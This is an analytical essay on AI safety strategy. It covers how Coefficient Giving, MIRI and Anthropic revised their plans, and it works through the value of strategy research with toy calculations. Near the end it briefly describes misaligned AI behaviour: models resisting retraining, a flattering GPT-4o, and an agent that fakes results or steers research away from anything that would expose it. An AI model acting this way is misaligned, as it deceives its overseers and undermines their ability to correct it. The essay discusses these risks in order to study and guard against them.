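One of its inspirations was a success from 1991. As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force. Its report on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons impressed two US senators, who introduced a bill later that year. By 2013, the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. This suggests that a funder can do a lot of good by having experts ready before anyone knows exactly which law they will be needed for.

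In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, who lead the foundation, later sorted its AI work into three kinds. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do and where they are heading, for example by testing them for dangerous abilities. Safeguards include laws, company policies and technical methods of making AI safer. Capacity means training people and building organisations. The capacity work continues the field-building of 2020, but the emphasis on safeguards is a bigger change, because the foundation is now readier to back particular measures.

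The assumption about technical research failed most clearly. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) admitted that the foundation had spent too slowly on technical safety, at roughly $50 million in 2024. It had struggled to hire senior people and had been disappointed with the results of its earlier grants. It hadn't adjusted quickly enough as better AI models made the research more productive. Researchers could now study behaviour that they could previously only predict, such as a model's attempts to avoid being retrained.

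The foundation then asked for proposals on particular research topics and sped up its approval process. Its spending on technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Writing down an assumption might have helped it act sooner. For example, it could have recorded that technical research wasn't worth much more money until models began to show the predicted problems, and asked someone to check every six months whether they had. This wouldn't have solved the hiring problem, though.

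Berger also admitted in the letter that for several years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, and that people who predicted faster progress had been more accurate. Coefficient Giving now has a senior staff member preparing for the possibility that transformative AI arrives soon. But it still has no "single theory of change" for making AI go well, and spreads its grants across approaches that look useful in many futures.

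This is partly deliberate. Open Philanthropy said it had no institutional view on AI, because its staff and grantees often disagreed. Two groups it had funded published research pointing in opposite directions about whether language models would help someone carry out a biological attack. Berger wants the foundation to avoid what he calls the "strategic funder" trap, where a funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

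The reader who told Muehlhauser in 2021 that almost nobody had seriously tried to compare the options might not be satisfied with this. Berger and Oehlsen write that the foundation tests different theories of change and adapts to what it learns, but they don't say what result would count against a theory. Nearly any AI safety project would also fit under visibility, safeguards or capacity, so the categories alone aren't enough to explain why the foundation chose one grant over another.

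The foundation's stated preferences are more informative. Berger and Oehlsen want AI safety to keep support from both main American parties, are usually sceptical of regulation that wouldn't reduce the worst risks, and think it very important that democracies keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. A grantee who disagreed with the last of these might still get money, but would at least know the foundation's position. Berger acknowledged in 2025 that some parts of the foundation had no clear written strategy, and made fixing this a priority for the year.

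### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI has replaced its strategy several times. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. It later spent several years building communities of people interested in existential risk, then worked on the theory of intelligent agents. In 2017 it started a research programme that involved more engineering, but by December 2020 it had decided that the programme had largely failed.

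MIRI then spent two years looking for something better. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities, as it explained in a strategy update in early 2024. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they wouldn't, it hoped they would at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

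MIRI no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and it had become less sure that governments and the public would ignore the danger. Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking everyone how likely they thought AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario. MIRI still considered its new plan very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan it knew of was worse.

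A staff member disagreed in a footnote to the update. They accepted a short push on policy but thought MIRI had the greater advantage in research in the longer run. They wanted more technical work that could support safety standards, and expected to achieve more by persuading AI companies and scientists than by hoping for substantial regulation within three years. Publishing the disagreement was useful because readers can compare the prediction with what happened.

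Outsiders raised similar doubts. One supporter asked whether people MIRI had hired for technical ability could do work that needed quite different skills. A critic expected MIRI to gain little political influence while discouraging people from doing technical research. If the critic is right, the change of strategy could do harm even if MIRI's views on alignment are correct.

MIRI's work has changed a lot. According to MIRI (2025), it has a communications team and a governance team, and continues only a small amount of alignment research. Nate Soares, its president, and Yudkowsky published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the race. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, that team compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and prefers one in which countries build the off switch first and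 halt frontier AI later.

It is harder to tell whether the new assumption about governments is right. MIRI reported in late 2025 that its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year before, and that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. But Berger had seen less political appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and Anthropic observed in early 2026 that safety had yet to gain much traction in the US federal government. MIRI accepts that conversations can improve without any change in policy. It planned to hire someone to measure which arguments and forms of communication work, but it could also set a test closer to its goal. For example, it could decide in advance to reconsider its approach if no government has formally proposed any part of its draft agreement by a given date.

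MIRI also didn't know whether its supporters would pay for the new work. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, of the $6 million it wanted. About 155 returning donors gave 62% of the direct donations, and 195 new ones gave the rest. Many of its old supporters therefore stayed, though we can't tell from these figures how many left.

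### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes what the company would do across a range of scenarios, instead of betting on how hard alignment will be. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already mostly good enough, and Anthropic would make AI more useful and help with problems such as misuse. In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it, so Anthropic would develop safer training methods and persuade others to use them. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so Anthropic would gather evidence of this and try to get the world to stop developing it.

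This is a good example of a conditional plan, but it needs a way to tell which scenario is real. Anthropic warned that the signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and that a model might look safe until it became very powerful. The company would therefore keep acting as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had enough evidence against it, though it didn't specify how much.

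The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023, made part of the plan more definite. If a model passed a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic hoped the policy would put pressure on its own staff, encourage competitors to adopt similar rules, and create agreement about when AI had become dangerous. It also hoped governments would be ready to help by the time a single company could no longer manage the necessary safeguards.

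When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy in February, it assessed whether these hopes had been met. The pressure on its staff had worked, and the company had built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests to meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks. It put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and California, New York and the EU had begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks.

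Dangerous abilities proved harder to recognise than hoped. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic then supported a long trial in a real laboratory, which also gave ambiguous results. By the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available. The company introduced the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

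It had also expected governments to respond as AI became more capable, and they mostly hadn't. This mattered because some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. For instance, the research organisation RAND thought that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers wasn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

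Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It now publishes safety goals and grades its progress towards them, but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. It also promised to report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and to have outsiders review the reports in some circumstances.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies another weakness in the old policy. Passing a higher threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had passed one. The same problem arises with any revision trigger if the people who interpret the measurement also bear the consequences. They will be tempted to interpret it favourably, which is easier when it is ambiguous. An organisation can reduce the problem by having someone else interpret the measurement,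 or by deciding beforehand what to do if the result is unclear.

Critics were more concerned about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many of its commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the changes, replied to this kind of complaint in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

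In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This is only one person's memory, but it suggests that many employees didn't have the condition for revising the policy in mind, even though it was in writing.

Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic used one document as both a plan and a promise. People should revise a plan when they learn something, but a promise is valuable to others because they can rely on it even when it becomes hard to keep. If a competitor would slow down only if Anthropic did, it has to know which of Anthropic's statements will stay the same in the next revision. Version 3.0 separates the plan from the promises more clearly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less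 than five months after Version 3.0.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and left the other steps to be agreed with others. This is the same division as in its revised policy. The evaluators could also help with the weakness GovAI described, if they have the authority to say that a model has passed a threshold.

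### One plan or several?

MIRI and Coefficient Giving moved in nearly opposite directions after AI models improved. MIRI was surprised by how capable GPT-4 and its predecessor were, concluded that there was even less time for technical research, and turned to policy. Coefficient Giving saw that better models made experiments more productive and more than tripled its spending on technical research. Both could be right, because MIRI was asking whether researchers would solve alignment before someone built superintelligence, and Coefficient Giving was asking whether another million dollars of research would help.

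A small calculation shows when a field does better with several plans than with one. Suppose 100 people can work on plan A, which has a 60% chance of being the right approach, or plan B, which has a 40% chance. If *n* people work on the right plan, they succeed with probability *√n / 20*, so each extra person adds less than the one before. If everybody works on plan A, the chance of success is

*0.6 × √100 / 20 = 0.30*.

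If they divide equally, 50 people will be working on the right plan whichever it is, and the chance is

*√50 / 20 ≈ 0.35*.

Dividing the people is better here even though plan A is more likely to be right. But if the two groups get in each other's way enough to lower the chance of success by more than about 15%, they would do better to all choose plan A. A shared plan is also better when a small effort achieves nothing. If each plan needed at least 60 people, dividing them equally would be certain to fail. An international halt may be like this, since a few countries could ruin it by refusing to join.

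The portfolio seems the better default for research, because groups can usually work on different methods without harming each other. The case for a shared plan is stronger when people are trying to persuade the same government, or when one group's work changes the situation for everyone else.

Anthropic and MIRI are in the second position. Anthropic trains frontier models partly because it believes the most serious safety problems may appear only in such models, and that some safety methods work only on large models. In 2023 it recognised that this could speed up the spread of dangerous technology, and called it a difficult trade-off. MIRI believes that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die, so it wants careful companies to stop as well.

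If either succeeds, it can therefore set the other back. If MIRI persuaded governments to halt frontier training, Anthropic couldn't study the next generation of models. If Anthropic released a very capable model with a convincing safety report, policymakers might decide that companies had the danger under control, and MIRI would find it harder to argue for a halt. Neither could remove this conflict just by explaining its strategy more clearly.

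But their disagreement depends on facts that could become clearer. In its pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would try to stop the development of dangerous AI. The company also argues that a pause by one developer would mostly let less responsible ones take the lead, which is a reason to want the international agreement that MIRI is working on. Both would benefit if governments could check who is training large models and shut a project down. MIRI wants governments to have this off switch, and Anthropic would need them to have it if the evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario.

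Some donors already support more than one strategy. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main funders, gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026. A donor who isn't sure whether a halt is achievable can sensibly fund both campaigners for a halt and the researchers who would be needed if it doesn't happen. But the donor should ask each group how its work would affect the other's chances, since funding for two conflicting efforts may partly cancel out.

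### Agreeing to slow down

People can share an intermediate goal without sharing a theory of impact. MIRI noted that by the autumn of 2026, AI chief executives and over a thousand employees had called for a potential industry-wide slowdown. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei about pacing progress and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. MIRI had been asking for something much stronger for over two years.

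They want the time for different purposes. A company might want to test its models properly without losing customers to a faster competitor. Safety researchers might want a few more years to make their methods work. MIRI, in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), hoped for a halt lasting "a very long time", and Yudkowsky and Soares think people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, then leave alignment to those smarter humans.

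These groups can work together on the early steps, such as rules for outside evaluators or methods of checking how companies use their computers. Their agreement is most likely to break down when someone proposes to speed up again. A company that supported the slowdown to finish its safety tests will want to resume once it has passed them, and MIRI will probably consider passing them far from enough. It would help to ask supporters now what they would need to see before ending a slowdown. If their answers differ, they can still cooperate, but they shouldn't promise policymakers that a short pause will satisfy everyone.

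They also have to decide who must take part. Democracies might lose the advantage that Coefficient Giving wants them to keep if only American companies slowed down, but might not if China did too. MIRI has collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in China to show that the country is willing to engage on global AI governance, and updated the collection in October 2026. Such statements are a reason to start negotiating, but a better test of whether a joint slowdown could last is whether China and the US would let inspectors into their data centres.

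## How much effort strategy deserves

A team that spends a month deciding what to study has one less month to study it. That month is well spent if it is likely enough to lead the team to a sufficiently better choice.

### What a study can be worth

Suppose a team has twelve months and two possible research agendas. Agenda A improves the monitoring of current models, which helps most if transformative AI comes soon. Agenda B develops theory that takes longer to become useful. The team thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. The benefits in the table are invented.

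| Agenda | Transformative AI comes soon | It comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 80 | 55 |

Without further study, the team should choose A. If it could find out for certain when transformative AI will arrive, it would choose A half the time and B half the time, and would expect

*½ × 100 + ½ × 80 = 90*.

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 30, the difference between 90 and 60. Economists call this the value of information. But the study would use up part of the year. If the benefit shrinks in proportion to the time left, a study that takes *t* months pays for itself as long as

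*90 × (1 − t/12) > 60*,

so it can take up to four months, or a third of the project.

Real studies give only inconclusive evidence. Suppose this one gives the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. If the study's answer is "soon", A is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. If it is "late", B is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected value with the study is 70.5, and the study is worth doing only if it takes less than about 1.8 months.

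A study that is too unreliable is worth nothing, even if it is slightly better than a coin toss. If it is right with probability *a* and says "late", B is the better choice only when

*30 + 50a > 100 − 80a*,

which means that *a* has to be above about 54%. Below that, the team would choose A whatever the study found. Above it, the team expects 25 + 65*a*.

| Accuracy of the study | Expected benefit, before subtracting the time | Longest study worth doing |
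|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | None |
| 60% | 64 | 0.8 months |
| 70% | 70.5 | 1.8 months |
| 80% | 77 | 2.6 months |
| 90% | 83.5 | 3.4 months |
| 100% | 90 | 4 months |

The best length of study is usually shorter than the longest one that would still beat no study, because people tend to learn the most in the first few weeks. If one month of study gives 70% accuracy and a second month raises it only to 75%, the team expects about 64.6 after one month and 61.5 after two. The team should therefore stop after one month, even though two would still be better than none.

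People who are already confident have less reason to study the question. If the team thinks there is an 80% chance that transformative AI comes soon, A is worth 84, and perfect knowledge would raise that only to 96. A study with 70% accuracy would then be useless, because even after a result of "late", the team should still think the chance of "soon" was about 63% and stay with A. Only a study with more than 82% accuracy could change the team's choice.

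The example leaves out the chance of finding a new option, which may be the best reason to think about strategy. Suppose the team hasn't thought of agenda C, which is worth 75 no matter when transformative AI arrives. If a search has a one in four chance of finding it, the team's expected value is 63.75, so searching is worthwhile if it takes less than about three weeks.

It also leaves out the study's value to other teams. If nine other teams will face the same choice next year, a study with 70% accuracy is worth 10.5 to each, or 94.5 in total. That is more than the 60 the first team would lose by spending its whole year on the study. A funder or a specialist group can therefore justify far more strategy research than a single team can, provided that other people see and believe the results.

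### Years of effort and small gains

Getting people to believe the results of strategy research has been a serious problem. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that several people, including him, had spent years trying to work out which goals were worth pursuing, and that it wasn't clear they understood the strategy much better than before. Some recent research had helped a little, but the answers depended on many factors, and researchers had studied only a few of them in depth. It was also very hard to produce work that was probably right, convincing to others and thorough enough to guide action.

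The research he had found most informative was mostly about facts and forecasts, including studies of how AI performance grows with computing power, estimates of when transformative AI might arrive, and an analysis of the supply chains for computer chips. This fits the view of a commenter on Rozendal and colleagues' essay, who thought there was little room left for useful strategy research that didn't draw on data or practical experience. The commenter thought people concerned with existential risk had already found most of what they could without data or practical experience, such as that humans cause much more of the risk than nature does.

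The commenter argued that if more of this research were valuable, specific results from the previous five years should have been easy to name, given how much effort places like the Future of Humanity Institute had put into it. Instead, the commenter wanted more complete data on AI research, a list of milestones for forecasters, and interviews with US officials about how they understood AI. The commenter held this view tentatively and acknowledged that some people whose judgement they respected disagreed.

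One of the essay's authors agreed that strategy research needs some data but thought that a fairly small amount could support a lot of useful work. The commenter pointed out that the two views led to different predictions, and that valuable results within a few years would support the author's view. The author hoped to produce such results but warned that foundational research may take time.

In the spring of 2023, a team at Rethink Priorities (2023) planned to spend a quarter of its time on "strategic clarity research" and most of the rest helping people start new projects to reduce existential risk. It thought the effective altruism community did too little of this research, but worried that a relatively junior team might do it badly and make little progress. About a month after publishing the plan, the team dropped the research to concentrate on the new projects.

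This is weak evidence that strategy research fails, since the team had hardly begun. Rethink Priorities gave other reasons, mainly that the programme for new projects was very ambitious and the team was small. A colleague also continued a separate research agenda on strategic clarity. The case is better evidence of how long a detailed plan lasts. The team focused mainly on revisiting its strategy from about November to March, then changed the new strategy significantly after two or three months of carrying it out. It kept its main choice, to help start new projects, which became more important. A shorter planning period might have produced the same choice and left the details for later.

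The reader who told Muehlhauser that almost nobody had seriously tried had also asked staff at several research groups, who said that nobody was working out which policies would lead to which intermediate goals. Some called this gap a bottleneck, or said the work was a job for another organisation. The reader thought the field could learn from forestry and risk management, which have long experience of planning decades ahead. If the field had skipped the standard methods, its poor results are weak evidence of what those methods could achieve.

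That reply was stronger in 2021 than it is now. People have since surveyed experts on possible goals, compared visions of success and written detailed scenarios. Some of this work can guide choices, for instance by showing that better cybersecurity suits almost every vision, but it hasn't settled the larger disagreements.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A study that covers only one of many factors is weak evidence and will rarely change anyone's choice by itself, as Muehlhauser found, but several such studies together can. The team that was 80% confident of early arrival would be right to ignore one study with 70% accuracy. If two such studies both indicated late arrival, and their errors were independent, the team should lower its probability of early arrival to about 42% and switch to B. Someone who judged each study separately would have called both useless. Two studies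 based on the same forecasts or the same few conversations, however, count for little more than one.

### Discoveries nobody planned

Some critics think too much strategy can do harm as well as waste time. When the Google DeepMind team explained why it had started choosing interpretability projects by their practical use, Ngo replied that people who reason about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years may steer themselves away from important science. He thought curiosity and a wish to uncover deep truths had often driven such science. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory.

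Galileo looks like another good example. Bau (2025), who runs an interpretability lab, describes in *In Defense of Curiosity* how Galileo heard about a Dutch spyglass in 1609, built his own within days and soon improved its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian senators ships that would not be visible to the naked eye for hours, and they doubled his salary. Bau writes that Galileo "was just curious" when he then pointed the instrument at the sky, where it had no military or commercial use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

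A reader objected that Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, and edited the essay to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Galileo didn't need to predict any practical benefit, but he had a question that his observations could help answer. He also depended on the practical work of others. A spectacle-maker had tried to patent a spyglass the year before, and Venetian craftsmen already made excellent glass.

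This makes the example less of a problem for strategic clarity than it first appears. A researcher who cannot say how a discovery would be used may still be able to say what they hope to learn, why the answer is uncertain and what observation would settle it. These are good reasons to study something, but they are weaker than a theory of impact, because answering a fascinating question about AI may not make AI any safer.

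Famous discoveries are also a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 researchers follow their curiosity and 1% make a breakthrough, while 100 work back from a goal and 2% do. There will be ten unplanned breakthroughs and two planned ones, so five out of six will be unplanned even though planning doubled the chance of making one. To compare the methods, we would also need to count the researchers who failed, most of whom are forgotten.

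Another limit is that Newton and Darwin had no deadline. If transformative AI arrives in five years, a theory that takes twenty years to become useful will be too late to affect it. Ngo could answer that nobody knows how long a theory will take, and that a narrow plan might miss the only idea that would have worked. That is a reason for a field to support some open-ended research, but it doesn't help an individual decide whether to do it.

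Another question is whether discoveries do good. One reader hesitated to encourage more researchers to follow their curiosity, because curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field had set this aside when it began to build ever larger networks and chase measurable results. He acknowledged that this answer wasn't fully satisfactory, since it is easy to explain the past in a way that suits one's theory.

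Ngo values some kinds of curiosity more than others. He wants research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise before relying on it. Within AI safety, only interpretability and the theory of intelligent agents seem robustly good to him, and he is unsure whether much of the rest helps or harms. This is a view about which work leads to good outcomes, so his position itself relies on some strategy. Another AI safety researcher replied that most progress comes from practical, step-by-step work. They disagree partly about whether such work can reduce the risk from AI enough, which a list of great scientists can't settle.

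### Funding that tolerates failure

Studies of how funders treat scientists provide better evidence than individual stories. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding US biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, chooses outstanding scientists and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, has mostly funded specific projects and been less forgiving when renewing grants.

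According to Nintil, a blog that examined the study in detail, HHMI renews more than 80% of its awards and gives scientists it doesn't renew two years of reduced support. HHMI scientists receive a median of about 16 years of funding, whereas an ordinary NIH grant lasts about five years and has roughly a 30% chance of renewal.

The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prizes early in their careers. After adjusting for earlier differences between the groups, it estimated that HHMI's support increased the number of papers by 39%, and the number of papers in the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. Their subjects became more novel too, judging by the keywords on their papers. This suggests that they took more risks, which led to more failures as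 well as more successes.

However, HHMI didn't choose scientists at random. Nintil points out that those it chose already had, on average, 2.28 times as many of the most cited papers as the comparison group. By the end of their careers they had 2.65 times as many, a much smaller change than the 96% estimate. This comparison is unadjusted, so it doesn't give the true effect either. But HHMI's interviewers may have noticed promising qualities that don't appear in publication records, in which case some of the estimated benefit came from choosing well. It is also uncertain whether the approach would work for more than a small elite, as Azoulay acknowledged.

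Even if the whole effect is real, it doesn't show that research goes better without a purpose. HHMI's scientists submitted a short description of the research they planned, and the best of them presumably had excellent reasons for their plans. HHMI gave its scientists more time, more freedom to change direction and less reason to fear an early failure. The study is therefore better evidence about when a funder should demand results than about whether a researcher should know what they are trying to find out.

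Its use of citations to measure success is a further problem for AI safety, because citations show that other scientists found a paper useful, not that it made anything safer. A discovery about how language models work might get thousands of citations because it helps companies build more powerful models. A funder that copied HHMI could therefore get more highly cited papers and still do harm.

A mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), which Nintil discusses, also supports stopping projects early. In the model, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and dropping those that don't show promise. The Google DeepMind team's rule of reviewing an exploratory project after about two weeks is similar. But the model assumes a fixed supply of projects. If researchers know that a funder will stop anything that looks unpromising after a year, they may never propose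 a project that needs three years to show results. An AI safety funder can partly avoid this by agreeing with researchers at the start what progress to expect and when, so that it doesn't judge slow projects on the timetable of fast ones.

### Teaching founders to test their theories

Business is an easier place to study whether people do better when they state and test their theories, because many people start companies and some results appear quickly. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* describes the first randomised trial, which followed 116 Italian startups for about a year. Both groups received ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The researchers also taught one group to set out a framework that predicted how well the idea would do, then test its hypotheses rigorously.

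For example, a founder who wants to sell meal kits to busy parents might assume that parents dislike planning meals, would pay extra to avoid it, and would keep paying after the first month. The founder could test each assumption separately before hiring anyone. If the tests show that parents enjoy planning meals but hate shopping, the founder will know what to change.

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with three later ones in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total. Founders who learned the scientific approach were more likely to abandon their ideas. They were also more likely to make one or two radical changes to them, such as choosing a different kind of customer, and less likely to make none or more than two. They performed better on average, and making one or two changes was associated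 with better performance.

Camuffo and colleagues suggest two explanations. A theory tells founders what kind of solution they are looking for, so they search more efficiently and need fewer attempts to find a good direction. It also makes them more doubtful, because they notice more ways their idea could fail, and so they give up on a bad idea sooner.

The finding about radical changes needs some caution because it has changed from one paper to the next. The small trial suggested that training led to more of them. An earlier version of the larger study, also called *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported fewer. The published version reports that founders tended to make one or two. Each result may be a fair reading of the data and analysis available at the time, but the researchers developed their explanations after seeing the results, so these still need a separate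 test. The increase in abandoned ideas is more convincing because it appeared in all three new trials.

Abandoning more ideas isn't always good, though. Suppose that 10 out of 100 ideas are good and that pursuing a bad idea wastes one unit of effort. Untrained people pursue all 100, while trained people drop half of the 90 bad ideas but also 2 of the 10 good ones. The training saves 45 units and loses two good ideas, so it helps only if a good idea is worth less than 22.5 units. In a field where a few successes matter enormously, people who learn to doubt their ideas may do worse overall even though they waste less effort. A team can reduce this danger by asking what it would lose by wrongly dropping an idea, and by running a quick further test of any idea that could be exceptionally valuable.

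The trials' results apply only partly to AI safety. A company can see whether customers pay, but as Rozendal remarked, organisations that work on existential risk have no feedback as clear as profit. Even with training, a safety team can't test whether its work prevents a catastrophe. But it can test the earlier links in its theory of impact, for instance by asking whether a method works on a second model or whether a developer would use it. The trials are good evidence for writing down and checking those links, but much weaker evidence for long arguments about what the world will be like in 2040.

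These results also don't show that people should spend more time on planning, because both groups had the same number of sessions. The treated founders spent some of that time learning to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. A safety team might get much of the same benefit by changing what it does in its existing planning meetings.

### When AI does more of the research

Choosing a problem may take up a larger share of researchers' time as AI takes over more of the work that follows. Suppose a team spends one month choosing a project and eleven months carrying it out. If AI makes the second part ten times as fast, it takes 1.1 months, and choosing goes from 8% of the total time to 48%. That larger share doesn't by itself make choosing the most important part, because a task can take up more time than it deserves.

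Faster research can make some choices unnecessary. In the example at the start, the team could do a year's worth of work on both agendas in under three months. If the benefits of the two agendas can be added together, the total would be 130 if transformative AI came soon and 100 if it came late. The team would do both whatever the forecast, so studying when transformative AI will arrive would waste time. Similarly, a researcher who can run an experiment overnight shouldn't spend a week debating whether to run it.

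Other choices become more important, particularly when a whole line of work might do harm. Suppose that 60% of a team's projects do one unit of good and 40% do one unit of harm, so the average project does 0.2 units of good. If the team found a general way to raise the share of good projects to 70%, the average would double to 0.4. Because the improvement applies to every project, it would add 2 units of good for a team that completes ten projects and 20 units for one that completes a hundred.

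AI-assisted researchers should spend less time choosing between similar experiments and more time on questions that affect many experiments, such as who will use the results and whether those results could help someone build dangerous systems sooner. The Google DeepMind interpretability team already works somewhat like this. It thinks about strategy every so often, picks promising areas and then looks for projects within them, rather than working out the purpose of every project from first principles.

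This assumes that people's time limits the research. A team short of computing power still can't run every experiment, so choosing carefully remains valuable. The time needed to check results may also become the limit. A team that can produce a hundred papers but check only ten has to decide which ten to check, and might have done better to choose ten projects at the start.

AI systems could help with strategy too, by looking for missing options, finding objections or comparing a plan across hundreds of scenarios. They may be less reliable at judging which strategy is best. Developers can train a system to write programs by running the programs and checking whether they work, but they have no similar way to score a forty-year plan for humanity. An AI system trained to produce strategies that people like might learn to flatter their existing views, as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o did with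 its users.

An AI with goals of its own poses a more serious difficulty. The debate safety case covers an agent that might sabotage research by faking results. An agent that helped choose the research could do damage without faking anything, by recommending projects that would never expose it. People would struggle to notice this because there are usually respectable reasons to prefer one project to another. For now, that is a good reason for people to make the final choice of goals themselves and to ask for the strongest case against any recommendation.

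### Acting before the strategy is clear

Muehlhauser's 2021 advice was for people who had to choose a job or project before anyone had resolved these questions. He called it tentative and hoped readers would think the situation through for themselves and take care not to do accidental harm.

He suggested that they give extra weight to what they would learn from a job, including what they were good at, and to the skills and reputation they would gain. Someone who isn't sure whether to work on regulation or technical standards might take a post at a government agency that deals with both. Even if the first project achieves little, they will know more about how officials make decisions and may be able to help with whichever approach proves better. Because they study the question while doing useful work, the study takes much less extra effort than it did for the team with two agendas.

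He also recommended preparing for the period when people would make the most important decisions about AI. He expected many of those decisions to come from technology and national security officials, large AI companies, and perhaps a few chipmakers. People could spend years earning and deserving the trust of these groups while they kept thinking about how to use their influence.

That part of the advice depends heavily on timing. Muehlhauser guessed that the decisive period would most likely last between 2 and 15 years. Suppose it began in 2026, and someone started a career then that would make them influential in 2036. If the period lasted fifteen years, they would have influence for the last five, but if it lasted two, they would be eight years late. Someone who takes the possibility of a short period seriously should look for a role in which they could be useful within a year or two, perhaps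 by assisting a person who already has influence.

People could also help others enter the field and develop the skills it needs. This is useful under many strategies, but it has the same timing problem, and a larger field will do more harm if it agrees on the wrong goal.

Muehlhauser advised most people who wanted to try strategy research to prepare first by reading widely, talking at length to people who had worked on the problem for years, and getting experience in government or at a leading AI company, ideally both. Otherwise, they might recommend something an official could have told them was impossible.

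He also suggested a quicker route, which was to answer a narrow question that someone more experienced had identified as important for a decision. The researcher might not need to know the full reason for the question. For example, a newcomer could collect evidence on how often companies have moved abroad to avoid regulation, without first deciding whether AI progress should be faster or slower.
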